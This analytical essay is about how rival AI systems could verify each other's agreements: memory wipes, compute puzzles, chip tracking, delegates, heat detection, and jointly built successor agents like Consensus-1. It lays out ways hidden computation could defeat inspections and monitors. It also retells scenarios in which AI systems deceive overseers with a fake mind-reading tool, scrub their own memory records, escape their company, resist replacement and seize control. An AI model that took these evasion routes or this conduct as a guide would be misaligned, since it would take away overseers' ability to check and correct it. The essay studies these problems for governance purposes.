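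Amodo wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of main memory on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, along with the attached drive. It also timed the method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled the results up to the newer GB200. It estimated that wiping one GB200 compute tray, a single server in a rack, would take 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. Disks slow down badly during long writes, and Amodo's test drive, rated at 4,000 megabytes a second, averaged about 160. The GB200 times are projections from smaller equipment, although people sometimes cite them as a test of a whole rack.

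The machine has to fill all its memory at once, or Fund 1 could move a secret from disk to disk ahead of the test. Network switches also contain memory, and Amodo has yet to work out how to wipe it. The software that runs the wipe has to stay in memory too. Amodo hopes to get the unwiped memory below one gibibyte, about a billion bytes. That is a tiny fraction of 500 terabytes, but it could hold 80,000 copies of Thompson's altered compiler, or a neural network with two billion four-bit weights.

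A wipe shows what is in memory at one moment, and Fund 1 could bring the hidden program back through any cable that Fund 2 isn't watching. Amodo Design proposes combining wipes with network taps and repeated calculations, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats memory checks as an optional extra. Such checks may be most useful when communication is also limited. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and an outside link with enough bandwidth for text but too little for training.

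If that outside link carries 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. If Fund 2 wiped the chips every few hours and let Fund 1 reload only the agreed weights, very little secret training could survive. Wiping that often would be possible if each wipe took 43 minutes, though it would use up much of the chips' time, but it would not be possible if each wipe took 24 hours. Fund 1 could move its disks out of the racks to a place where both sides can watch what goes in and out of them.

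An AI system has more to lose from a wipe than an ordinary server does, because its memory holds everything it has learned. If it wiped all its machines at once, it would stop existing and depend on whoever held the copy to reload it. It could wipe its machines in turn, but then the secret could move between machines to avoid being erased.

### Keeping the processors busy

An empty machine can still load a second program later and run it whenever the processor is idle. People discussing online how AI systems might check each other have suggested keeping the processor fully busy. If the agreed program needs only part of the capacity of Fund 1's machine, Fund 2 sets puzzles that use up the rest. The puzzles have to be hard to solve but easy to check.

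One such puzzle is to find an input whose hash begins with a given number of binary zeros. Nobody knows a better method than trying one input after another, and each extra zero doubles the expected number of tries. Suppose Fund 1's machine can compute 100 billion hashes a second and the payment program takes 60 per cent of its time. The remaining 40 per cent allows about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> (2<sup>47</sup>) tries an hour. A single puzzle with 47 zeros would take an hour on average, but the actual time would vary widely. With 1,024 puzzles of 37 zeros each, the expected total is the same, and the actual total typically differs from it by only about 3 per cent. Fund 2 can check each answer with one hash.

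But Fund 2 has to know how much work Fund 1's machine can do and the least work the puzzles require. Fund 1 could run the machine slowly whenever Fund 2 measures it. It could also buy a Bitcoin-mining machine for a few thousand dollars. These machines try around 200 trillion hashes a second, so one would finish the hour's puzzles in under a second and leave the main processor free. Fund 2 could choose puzzles that need the same circuits as neural networks, but a superintelligence might know a faster way to solve those too. If it could solve them in half the expected time, a fifth of the machine in this example would be idle.

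An honest agent also has reason to refuse, because while it works on the puzzles it can't think about anything else, including whether someone is attacking it. A much stronger agent might impose the puzzles on a weaker one and offer protection in return. Two equally strong agents would both have to work on them at the same time, and neither could be sure that the other had no computing power to spare.

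Measuring the processors while they do their normal work would be less wasteful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes fitting data centres with sensors such as power meters. The readings give an estimate of how much computing the chips did in total. Auditors repeat some of the declared jobs and check whether the declared jobs together add up to that total. Fund 1 could cheat by declaring that a job needs 100 hours when an efficient version needs 80, and using the other 20 for something else. To catch this, the auditors need to know how fast a job could run and how much power it should draw, which the paper lists among the problems researchers still have to solve.

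Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider a related scheme in which AI companies log every job and outsiders audit the logs. They think their basic method would fail if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, that is the work of 12,000. An error that size may be acceptable when the goal is to slow down an industry, but 12,000 chips are more than enough to run one hidden planner.

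### Machines nobody declared

Baker and colleagues write about states and about computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. They divide the problem into four goals, which correspond fairly closely to the claims Fund 2 has to check.

| What the states have to verify | The matching claim |
|---|---|
| Declared models and their outputs came about as the owner says | Execution |
| Declared models, data and code have the required properties | Behaviour |
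| The owner has accounted for all use of known data centres | Completeness, on known machines |
| Nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips | Completeness, on unknown machines |

One paper describes six "layers" of verification. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Taps and sensors can't reveal anything about a building that no inspector has found, so for hidden sites the layers that depend on people matter most. Those may be the ones that would fail against a superintelligence. A government needs thousands of engineers to build a secret data centre, and any of them might talk, but if an agent does the work with copies of itself that share its goals, no worker has a motive to report the site.

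For human governments, analysts mostly prefer tracking AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives several reasons. Secret data centres may be hard to spot, and better distributed training methods will let many small sites do the work of a large one. But every site needs AI chips, which come through a narrow supply chain that inspectors could watch from the factory onwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also relies on chip tracking.

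Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that they stay there. Alternatively, they could estimate where a chip is by timing how quickly it signs a challenge. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres from the inspector. But if the owner extracts the chip's private key, another device near the inspector can answer while the chip runs somewhere else.

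Chips that already exist are much harder to account for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, despite American export controls, smugglers had brought AI hardware into China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 alone. Given Epoch AI's range, an inspector who started counting now would be unsure of the total by the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

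Finding the chips wouldn't necessarily show who uses them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, concludes that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The remote chips may be in a declared building in another country, under another company's name. Fund 1's second computer could likewise be rented.

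These figures come from a setting in which one side enforces the rules and the other has no duty to help, so an agreement with inspections on both sides should do better. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, describes such an agreement in detail. In its recommended scenario, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, inspectors are expected to track 98.5 per cent of existing chips under the plan. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, mention a figure of about 99 per cent, but that is the share of AI computing power in data centres large enough to declare, not the share that inspectors would track.

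Plan A can tolerate some failure because it only has to keep a hidden project far behind. In the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or 0.25 per cent of the world's total of around 200 million. Ordinary electronics wouldn't help it much. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could link together in secret.

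Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the two countries would still have to trust the declarations they started from. This is right, and it is the completeness claim again, because the percentage of chips tracked is only as accurate as the estimate of the total. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that unmonitored computing power offers a way round almost any limit on AI research. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a task every year, after six years the untracked 1.5 per cent of chips could do what 96 per cent could do at the start.

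If chip tracking works, it is because very few companies can make advanced chips. Two superintelligences might each be able to build a chip factory underground, or compute with something no inspector would recognize as a chip. The best time for them to agree on a count of chips would be early, while both still depended on the same human suppliers.

### Honest delegates

In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told delegates that Cuban defectors had flown the planes that had just bombed Cuba's airfields. He held up a photograph of one of the planes as evidence. The CIA had painted the planes to look Cuban and hadn't told him. An inspector who could have read Stevenson's mind would have found that he believed what he said.

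A superintelligence could send a delegate that is just as sincere. It might build a smaller AI system that wants to keep its promises, give this delegate false memories of being the whole agent, and have it negotiate. Fund 2 could then read all of the delegate's code, prove that it keeps agreements, wipe and reload its hardware, and check every machine Fund 2 knows about. The results would all be true, but the larger system could still overrule the delegate later.

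Hidden computation is a problem because an agent that wants to be inspected may first have to make itself smaller. A superintelligence might be spread over millions of machines, too many for anyone to examine. One suggestion in online discussions is that such an agent could condense itself into a single box for a rival to study. But the rival can learn about the whole agent from the box only if no part of the agent is running elsewhere, or if the box controls the parts that are.

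Fund 2 can test for control to some extent by asking the delegate to make a sacrifice that only the owner of the resources could make, such as moving the full $10,000 into a locked account or dismantling a factory. If the factory is dismantled, the delegate had at least enough influence to make that happen. The same asymmetry applies as before, because a demonstration can show that the delegate can move the money but not that nobody else can. A larger system could also let the delegate pass by secretly carrying out its requests, as long as the prize was worth more than the factory. The more of the agent's resources the test uses up, the less remains for anything behind the delegate to fight with, which is part of the appeal of handing everything over to a newly built agent.

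### A reply after 200,000 years

Everything so far assumes that the inspector can reach the machines quickly. Two superintelligences that had spread across a galaxy couldn't assume this. The bright disc of the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so sending a question from one edge to the other and getting an answer would take about 200,000 years, roughly two-thirds of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed. When the answer arrived, it would describe the rival as it had been 100,000 years earlier.

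Timed tests are useless at this distance. In 200,000 years, Amodo's one processor could compute about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> hashes, so a test that relies on it not having time to compute 65,536 would be pointless. The verifier would have to station an inspector next to the machines to run the tests. That inspector would be alone in the rival's territory, and the rival would have tens of thousands of years to extract its signing key or replace it with a copy. The verifier at home would then have to check the four original claims about its own inspector. This conclusion is inferred from the earlier problems, since the verification literature covers only one planet.

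### Heat in a cold universe

A distant verifier might hope to notice hidden computers by the heat they give off. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out a minimum for this heat. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. The radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at about 2.7 kelvin, so for a computer at that temperature:

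1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 2.7 × 0.693 ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per bit

One watt, about the power of a small torch, would then be enough for about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> erasures a second. If each step of arithmetic erased a thousand bits, one watt could support as much arithmetic as roughly 40,000 H100 chips, each of which uses about 700 watts. Nobody can build anything close to this efficient today. But Landauer's limit is the only one of these numbers that a verifier could rely on, and it allows this much computation on one watt.

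The computer still has to shed its heat, and a cold object radiates very little. At 3 kelvin, slightly warmer than the sky, a surface loses about 1.6 millionths of a watt per square metre more than it absorbs. The one-watt computer would need a radiator of about 0.6 square kilometres, and a one-megawatt computer would need one roughly the size of France. Someone hiding a computer could run it at room temperature instead. Each erasure would take about 110 times as much energy, but a radiator half the size of a credit card could shed one watt.

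Even the warm version would be nearly impossible to see. A telescope with 100 square metres of mirror, only one light year away, would catch about one photon from the one-watt computer every 4,000 years. These are rough calculations from textbook physics, not published estimates of how easy hiding would be, but the margin is very large. A verifier could notice a rival that used most of the light of a star, but not one on the other side of the galaxy that used as much power as a city or less.

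Heat doesn't set a firm limit on hidden computing, because Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information, not to computing as such. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing anything. It records every step, copies out the answer, and then runs the steps backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state. In principle, the only things it can't avoid are using space for the answer and correcting errors.

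Real devices also lose energy through friction and resistance. In simple models of reversible computers, the energy lost per step is proportional to the speed. A rival with 100 times as many processors could run each at a tenth of the speed and do ten times as much computation with the same power. A verifier who measures the rival's heat can therefore estimate roughly how many bits it has erased, but not how much computation it has done. To estimate the computation, the verifier would also need to know how much hardware the rival is using, which the heat measurement was meant to make unnecessary.

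A dispute about aliens bears on how much computation a silent rival might be doing. In 2017, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that nobody has seen other advanced civilizations because they may be storing their energy until the universe is colder. The universe cools as it expands, and Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase a bit, falls with the temperature. A civilization that waited until the far future could perform up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as many erasures with the same energy.

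Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that civilizations gain nothing in this way by waiting. The argument for waiting works only if a computer must heat the sky to get rid of unwanted information. But a computer could also pass the disorder to any system that isn't already as disordered as possible, and the universe today is full of such systems. The simplest example is a blank memory. At any temperature, a computer can swap each unwanted bit for one blank bit.

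Bennett, Hanson and Riedel seem to be right, because the original paper gave no physical model of the advantage it claimed, and when they built one, the advantage disappeared. Neither side was writing about inspections, so the implication for a verifier is again an inference. Silence is weak evidence of absence whichever side is right, because a quiet region might contain a dormant rival with its stored energy intact, as Sandberg and his co-authors' view would allow, or an active one pushing its waste into cold or orderly matter nearby, as their critics' view would.

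### Watching matter instead of minds

To seize territory, a hidden planner would need machines, energy and probably weapons, all of which are bulkier than a computer. A verifier could therefore watch mines, factories, power plants and launches instead of trying to find every computer. In the online debate about Plan A, one reader argued similarly that a secret project on Earth would probably attract attention if it had to build robots, use them to build better robots, and then make chips and drones in a world that otherwise lacked such industry. The exception would be a technology so good that it could produce an army in a basement.

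Monitoring physical activity would work if even the fastest rival needed more time to get from its first visible step to a decisive attack than the verifier needs to notice and respond. Hidden computation can shorten that time. A rival that might otherwise need two years of visible trial and error to develop a new weapon might need only three weeks if it had already run all the trials in simulation. The verifier would have to estimate how fast a rival could act on plans the verifier has never seen and may not be clever enough to imagine.

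At galactic distances, some weapons would also give little warning. A projectile moving at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light would cross 100,000 light years and arrive only ten years after the light from its launch. Watching for preparations would help more than watching for launches. Each kilogram of the projectile carries about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules, as much as a large power station produces in 200 years, and light from a build-up of that size would leave well before the weapon.

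A hidden computer could do its worst damage by using its rival's equipment, without building any of its own. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, wrecked around a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges by making them spin at the wrong speeds. The attack used Iran's own machinery and electricity. A superintelligence that spent a century secretly searching for flaws in its rival's proof checkers, locks and processors might need only a short message to take control of them. Monitoring the superintelligence's mines and factories would not reveal this threat. The defender would have to restrict what its own systems accept, and it could never be sure that it had fixed every flaw.

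For a limited agreement, Fund 2 may not need the full completeness claim. If the bank accepts only orders signed with the sealed key, Fund 2 needs to know that nothing else can move that $10,000, but it doesn't need to check everything Fund 1 owns. The second computer in the other building could still work on street cleaning, but it couldn't move the money unless it found a flaw in the bank's software.

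## Building a new agent together instead of inspecting the old ones

All the methods so far try to establish what Fund 1's existing machines do. Tim Freeman, a contributor to online discussions about advanced AI in the 2000s, proposed that an agent could instead prove what code it runs by letting a new machine replace it.

### From replacement to merger

Suppose the AI system managing Fund 1 wants to prove to Fund 2 that it runs source code S. Freeman's procedure has three steps:

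1. The two funds build a new machine together. Each watches the whole process, and both see that the finished machine runs S.
2. Fund 1's old system gives the new machine all its resources.
3. The old system shuts down.

The new machine has become Fund 1, so the statement "Fund 1 runs S" is now true. Fund 2 never has to find out what the old system was running, which might have been a neural network that neither side understood.

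Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, had already considered how AI systems might combine. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to companies. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners have to keep paying to make sure managers act in their interest. Two AI systems could create a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals and needs no such supervision. They would only have to check it once, while building it, which Dai thought would be "much easier" than verifying the code of an existing AI.

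In 2009 Dai combined this idea with Freeman's. Both funds agree on S, build one machine to run it, then hand over their resources and shut down. Dai called the technology this would require *secure joint construction*.

Dai conjectured that agents able to merge in this way can make exactly the same agreements as agents that know each other's source code. If AI systems could read each other's code, Dai expected them all to rewrite themselves to use the same decision procedure. A group of machines that follow one procedure is in effect a single machine spread over several places. One critic asked what anyone would then gain by describing two cooperating agents as one. Dai answered that the description is mostly a convenience, because a single machine doesn't have to recognize distant copies of itself or reach agreement with them.

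### The merge game and the source-swapping game

Other participants in the discussion turned the conjecture into two games for two players. In the *merge game*, each player names a joint plan for what both players will do and a fallback for what it will do alone. If the joint plans match, a joint machine carries out the plan; otherwise, each player uses its own fallback. In the *source-swapping game*, which is the setting of program equilibrium, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and always finishes with a choice.

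In the prisoner's dilemma, both funds can name the plan "both cooperate" with the fallback "defect", and each gets 2. If Fund 1 names a different plan, Fund 2 defects and Fund 1 gets at most 1, so neither fund has a reason to switch.

The funds could also agree on a less equal plan, in which Fund 2 always cooperates and Fund 1 defects with probability *q*. Their average payoffs are then:

Fund 1: 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

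Fund 2: 0*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 2*q*

If *q* is 0.4, Fund 1 gets 2.4 and Fund 2 gets 1.2. If Fund 2 named another plan, Fund 1 would defect and Fund 2 would do worse, so this plan is stable too. If *q* is 0.6, Fund 2 gets only 0.8. It can guarantee itself at least 1 by refusing the plan and defecting, so the plan fails. A player's *security value* is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does, which is 1 for both funds here.

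Some games also need *correlated* plans, in which both players act on the same random event. Suppose the funds can build a sea wall or plant a forest, and either project needs all their money. Fund 1 gets 3 from the wall and 1 from the forest, Fund 2 gets 1 and 3, and both get nothing if they choose different projects. If one coin toss decides for both, each gets 2 on average. If each tosses its own coin, they choose different projects half the time, and each gets only 1 on average.

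A joint machine can toss a coin. In the source-swapping game, each player can attach a 0 or a 1 to the same program, which adds the two numbers and builds the wall if the total is even or plants the forest if it is odd. If Fund 1 picks its number at random and Fund 2 picks without seeing it, the total is equally likely to be odd or even. Dai pointed out that whoever picks second could choose the outcome. The traffic gateway's commit-and-reveal method would prevent this.

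Once correlated plans are allowed, both games can sustain exactly the same payoffs, namely all the achievable ones that give each player at least its security value. The proof has two halves:

- No player will settle for less than its security value. In the merge game it can name a plan that the other won't name and use its safest strategy as a fallback. In the source-swapping game it can submit a program that ignores the other program and plays that strategy.
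- Any plan that gives both players at least their security values is stable if each player punishes a departure from it. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the most that one of two players can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other can hold it. A player that departs from the plan therefore gets no more than its security value.

The second half depends on players being able to randomize. Without randomness, the most a player can guarantee itself might be lower than the amount its opponent can hold it to. Participants couldn't at first settle which outcomes between those two amounts the source-swapping game could sustain.

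The result supports Dai's conjecture, but both games assume that the agreed program is the one that runs. Two methods can be equally powerful when they work, even if one is much harder to carry out.

### Refusing to hand over the money

A real merger has an extra step at which either side could back out. After the funds have built the joint machine, Fund 2 could keep its money and hope that Fund 1 hands over its own.

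Dai sketched a version of the game that includes this step. Each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each different program it receives. The players then decide whether to transfer their resources, and each machine moves for every player that transferred to it. Suppose both funds submit "cooperate if both funds have transferred; otherwise defect". A fund that keeps its money moves for itself, and its best move is to defect.

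| Fund 1's payoff, Fund 2's payoff | Fund 2 transfers | Fund 2 keeps its money |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 transfers** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Fund 1 keeps its money** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A fund never loses anything by transferring, and it gains 1 if the other fund transfers too. The extra step therefore does not change the outcome.

The payoffs in the table depend on the machine detecting whether a transfer is real. Suppose Fund 2 moves its $10,000 into the joint account but secretly keeps a password that the bank still accepts. The machine registers two transfers and sends Fund 1's money to the climate charity, while Fund 2 takes its money back and cleans its streets. Fund 1 gets 0 and Fund 2 gets 3, as in the original game.

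For more complicated dealings, Dai suggested that if Fund 2 fails to transfer, the joint machine should act exactly as Fund 1 would have acted, and vice versa. Neither fund then loses by transferring. However, the joint machine would have to contain Fund 1's private strategy in a form that Fund 2 can inspect. If Fund 1 supplied the strategy in a sealed component to keep it secret, Fund 2 would again have to trust code it couldn't read.

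### What supervised building settles

Joint construction helps most with the behaviour claim. Fund 2 may be unable to prove anything useful about a neural network that Fund 1 trained years ago. If the two funds build a new program together, they can choose one that is easy to prove things about, and either fund can reject any part it doesn't understand.

How much building the agent together helps depends on what the agent has to do. A machine that holds $20,000 and pays a charity needs only a few pages of code. One that manages and defends everything two superintelligences own may need abilities that today come only from training. Each side would then have to worry that the other had hidden a backdoor in the new network. And if Fund 1 insists on using its old program as S, joint construction will show that the new machine runs S but not what S will do.

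The translation claim is fairly easy to settle here, because each fund can compile S with its own compiler and compare the results.

Building together also makes the execution claim easier to check, because inspectors can watch the factory make a chip instead of taking a finished one apart. But they would still have to trust the chips inside the factory's machines and whoever supplied the silicon. If Fund 1 also supplies the microscope, the microscope's software could show Fund 2 a false image of a clean chip. Fund 2 could bring its own microscope, but Fund 1 might then worry that it does more than take images. A scanning tunnelling microscope, for example, can also move single atoms.

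A full merger has one advantage over any inspection, which is that both former owners have shut down by the end and can't tamper with the machine. An inspected machine normally stays with an owner who might tamper with it later.

That is true only if neither side has held anything back. Joint construction does little to establish this completeness claim. Fund 2 can watch the factory and see what went into the new machine, but not whether Fund 1 gave it everything, since hidden resources never pass through the factory. One participant in the discussion added that authority has to be transferred along with property. Banks, contractors and other AI systems may still take orders from the old agent, so Fund 2 would need to know that all of them had accepted the new one.

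### Who goes first, and how far apart

The same participant argued that neither side could safely change first. If each fund builds its own replacement, Fund 1's new agent shouldn't commit to cooperating until Fund 2 has been replaced too, and Fund 2 will reason the same way. The proposed solution was to make each replacement nearly identical to the agent it replaces. The only new part would be a rule for making binding agreements, and the rule would take effect once the other side had adopted it too. The fund that goes first then loses little beyond the effort of making the replacement.

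Two separate replacements also have to be sure that their confirmations got through. One suggestion was a long exchange of messages, so that a cheat would have to guess the one moment when cutting the connection would help. A single joint machine doesn't need this exchange, because it can check for itself whether both transfers have arrived.

Someone else suggested transferring the resources gradually. If the funds took turns to hand over $500, neither would ever have transferred over $500 more than the other. One reply was that instalments don't remove the risk. If the joint machine protects whoever transfers first, the funds can hand over everything at once. If it doesn't, a fund can still lose an instalment. Some assets, such as a legal privilege, can't be divided.

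Distance is a harder problem. Both sides have to be present at the construction, and Dai acknowledged that the proposal assumes the necessary technology. Two superintelligences spread across a galaxy couldn't run everything from one new machine, because its orders would arrive far too late. They would need copies in many places, and representatives of both sides would have to supervise the building of each one. Each copy would also have to decide whether a message from across the galaxy came from a genuine copy. These matters are most of the problem at this distance, but Dai's model leaves them out as details of the joint machine's design.

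An agent may also not want to be replaced. Dai's argument assumes agents that care about results and don't mind which machine achieves them. A person would probably object to dying so that a faithful copy could keep a contract, and an AI system that values its own survival might too. Even an agent indifferent to its own survival could refuse if it doubted that the successor would share its goals.

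### Agreeing on what to build

Dai said the aim was to make agreements enforceable without courts, not to remove the need for bargaining. In the prisoner's dilemma, the merge game can sustain equal payoffs of 2 each, but it can also give one fund as much as 2.5 and the other 1, and nothing in the game favors the equal plan.

Letting agents prove what code they run could even make bargaining worse. Suppose Fund 1 rebuilds itself to accept only the plan that gives 2.4 to itself and 1.2 to Fund 2, and proves this before Fund 2 has committed to anything. Fund 2 can then accept 1.2 or refuse and get 1. Each fund therefore has a reason to rush to commit first. An agent known to refuse such offers would not receive them, but it has to be willing to take 1 instead of 1.2.

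Adding the two sides' goals together doesn't work either. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that wants to turn at least 60 per cent of the universe into paperclips and another that wants to do the same with staples. Each scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. At most one can succeed, and a war could make both fail. Suppose a merged machine would have a 51 per cent chance of achieving the paperclip goal if it tried, and a 49 per cent chance of achieving the staple goal. If it maximizes the sum of the two scores, it will always make paperclips, so the staple AI will refuse to merge.

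Both might accept a machine that tosses a coin and then pursues the winner's goal. But a coin toss gives an expected score of 0.50, and making paperclips gives 0.51, so a machine that maximizes the sum would never toss the coin. Dai concluded that two AI systems that are rational by the usual standard might only agree to build a successor that isn't rational by that standard.

Different beliefs cause a similar problem. In Dai's other example, two AI systems find a locked safe, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each system values the contents at 3 and other uses of the dollar at 2, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own combination, so both try. A merged machine that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45 per cent chance, so it expects only 1.35 from an attempt and leaves the safe alone. Both systems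 expect to lose by merging, so neither agrees to it.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) works out what a joint machine should do when its two owners start with different beliefs. It looks for policies that nobody could improve for one owner without making the other worse off. Under such a policy, the machine gives more weight over time to the owner whose beliefs better predicted what it has observed. Suppose Fund 1 gave an event a 90 per cent chance and Fund 2 gave it 10 per cent. If the event happens, the weight on Fund 1's goals relative to Fund 2's becomes nine times what it was. Both funds can accept this in advance because each expects to be right, but they still have to bargain over the starting weights.

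Despite these problems, Dai's later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AI systems will probably coordinate much more easily than people do, for example by merging.

### Consensus-1

The most detailed accounts of a jointly built agent come from two scenarios, which are stories about how events might go and provide no evidence that such an agent would work.

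In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a story with two endings and say they recommend neither. In both endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems design a common successor called Consensus-1.

In one ending, both AI systems secretly have goals that conflict with those of humans. They tell their governments that Consensus-1 will want America and China to flourish, but they design it to serve their own goals. The two countries install it on new hardware under international monitoring in 2029, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. The monitors can confirm that the old AI systems are gone, but not what the new one will do.

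In the other ending, the American system, Safer-4, is loyal to its owners, but the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space. The two systems don't trust each other, so they design Consensus-1 to enforce their deal despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. A public peace treaty hides the private deal. Both countries then replace their chips at the same pace, starting with the most important ones.

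An appendix explains why neither side would cheat halfway through. Suppose each country starts with 100 units of computing power, and 30 per cent of the chips on both sides already run Consensus-1. If one country breaks the treaty, its Consensus-1 chips will be used against it, leaving it with 70 units against 130. The two sides also don't have to find every hidden data centre first, because Consensus-1 will search for the hidden ones once it runs most of the known ones.

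This protection is weaker when the sides are unequal. Earlier in the same ending, the American project has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. If the two start with 500 and 100 units, then at the 30 per cent stage America could cheat with 350 units against 250. It would keep an advantage until 40 per cent of the chips had been replaced. Computing power is a crude measure of strength, but the example shows that the exchange is most dangerous for the weaker side early on.

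The argument also depends on Consensus-1 being loyal to the treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that building such an agent will be easy once people know how to align superintelligences, because a method that can make an AI follow a specification can make it follow a treaty. But people who know how to build a loyal agent must still convince a rival that they have built one, and they could use the same skill to give it a hidden loyalty to one side. In the ending where humanity dies, the American system fools its overseers with a fake mind-reading tool that gives accurate results in every test. The story doesn't explain how the Chinese system avoids being fooled in a similar way.

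Gatlen raises this objection in a response to *AI 2027*. If the American system is much more capable, the Chinese one can't tell whether the design it is helping to build contains a trick. Gatlen compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't spot a bad car offer less for every car. The weaker AI would demand a larger share to make up for the risk, perhaps more than the stronger one would give. Gatlen adds that an AI's values may be so mixed up with the rest of its network that nobody could extract them and combine them with another's in a reasonable time.

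As an alternative, Gatlen proposes a lottery. Suppose a war would have a 50 per cent chance of destroying both systems, a 40 per cent chance of leaving the American one in control, and a 10 per cent chance of leaving the Chinese one in control. They could instead agree to delete one at random, with an 80 per cent chance that the American one survives and a 20 per cent chance that the Chinese one does. Both would double their chances without combining any values. But the loser would have to be deleted completely, and Gatlen sees no obvious way for either side to be sure of that.

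Consensus-1 returns in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where three AI systems design it. Deep-2, a Chinese system, and Agent-4, which has escaped from an American company, have their own goals, while Elara-3 is loyal to the United States. The three agree that Deep-2 will get half of space and the others a quarter each.

| | Kokotajlo and colleagues, treaty ending | AI Futures Project |
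|---|---|---|
| What prevents cheating before the new chips are ready | Both sides replace chips at the same pace | Inspectors confirm that about 90 per cent of AI computing power is off and that the fast links between the remaining chips are cut |
| How long the replacement takes | Several months | Nearly a year |
| What happens to hidden computing power | Consensus-1 hunts for it | Intelligence agencies try to keep it below 5 per cent of the total |
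| How sure the designers are of Consensus-1's goals | The story doesn't say | "not entirely confident" |

The later scenario gives a more careful account of the months before the new agent takes over. At first it relies on measures that inspectors can check by looking, and later it relies on devices that monitor what each server does. It also includes the caveats that the treaty could collapse at any time and that the version in which it holds was easier to write about.

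The story gives less detail about how the three systems check one another's work. AI Futures Project explains that they are right to trust Consensus-1 "because they designed it", but the three are rivals, and each could have tried to hide something in the design. Earlier in the story, Elara-3 and Agent-4 spend a week testing each other with access to complete memory records. Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its own records, and the human experts find the results ambiguous. That is a good reason to build a new system instead of inspecting Agent-4, but also a reason to worry about letting Agent-4 help design it.

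The three systems don't complete the kind of merger Dai described, either. Agent-4 and Deep-2 keep running while they wait for their share of space, and when they sign the treaty, they keep their plan to seize control in case the treaty fails. Dai's procedure would have required both systems to hand over everything and shut down.

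## How much certainty an agreement needs

The three AI systems in the later scenario sign their treaty without being entirely confident in the agent they have designed. That could still be sensible, because an agreement needs only enough confidence to be a good bet. Some researchers who study programs that prove things about each other take a similar view. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld wonders which real programs anyone could prove things about. He and Filan, his interviewer, treat the proofs as a metaphor for agents that have good beliefs about each other.

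### When cooperating is worth the risk

Suppose Fund 1 has passed Fund 2's inspection. Let *r* be the probability that Fund 1 runs the program it showed, which cooperates if Fund 2 cooperates and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs, Fund 2 gets 2 from cooperating if the program is genuine and 0 if it is false, for an average of 2*r*. If Fund 2 defects, Fund 1 does too, and Fund 2 gets 1. Cooperating is therefore better for Fund 2 whenever *r* is above 1/2.

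A false program may cost Fund 2 much more than that. If it leaves Fund 2 with −*L* instead of 0, cooperating pays when:

2*r* − *L*(1 − *r*) > 1, or *r* > (1 + *L*)/(2 + *L*)

| Loss if Fund 1 cheats (*L*) | Confidence Fund 2 needs (*r*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.9 |
| 98 | 0.99 |
| 998 | 0.999 |

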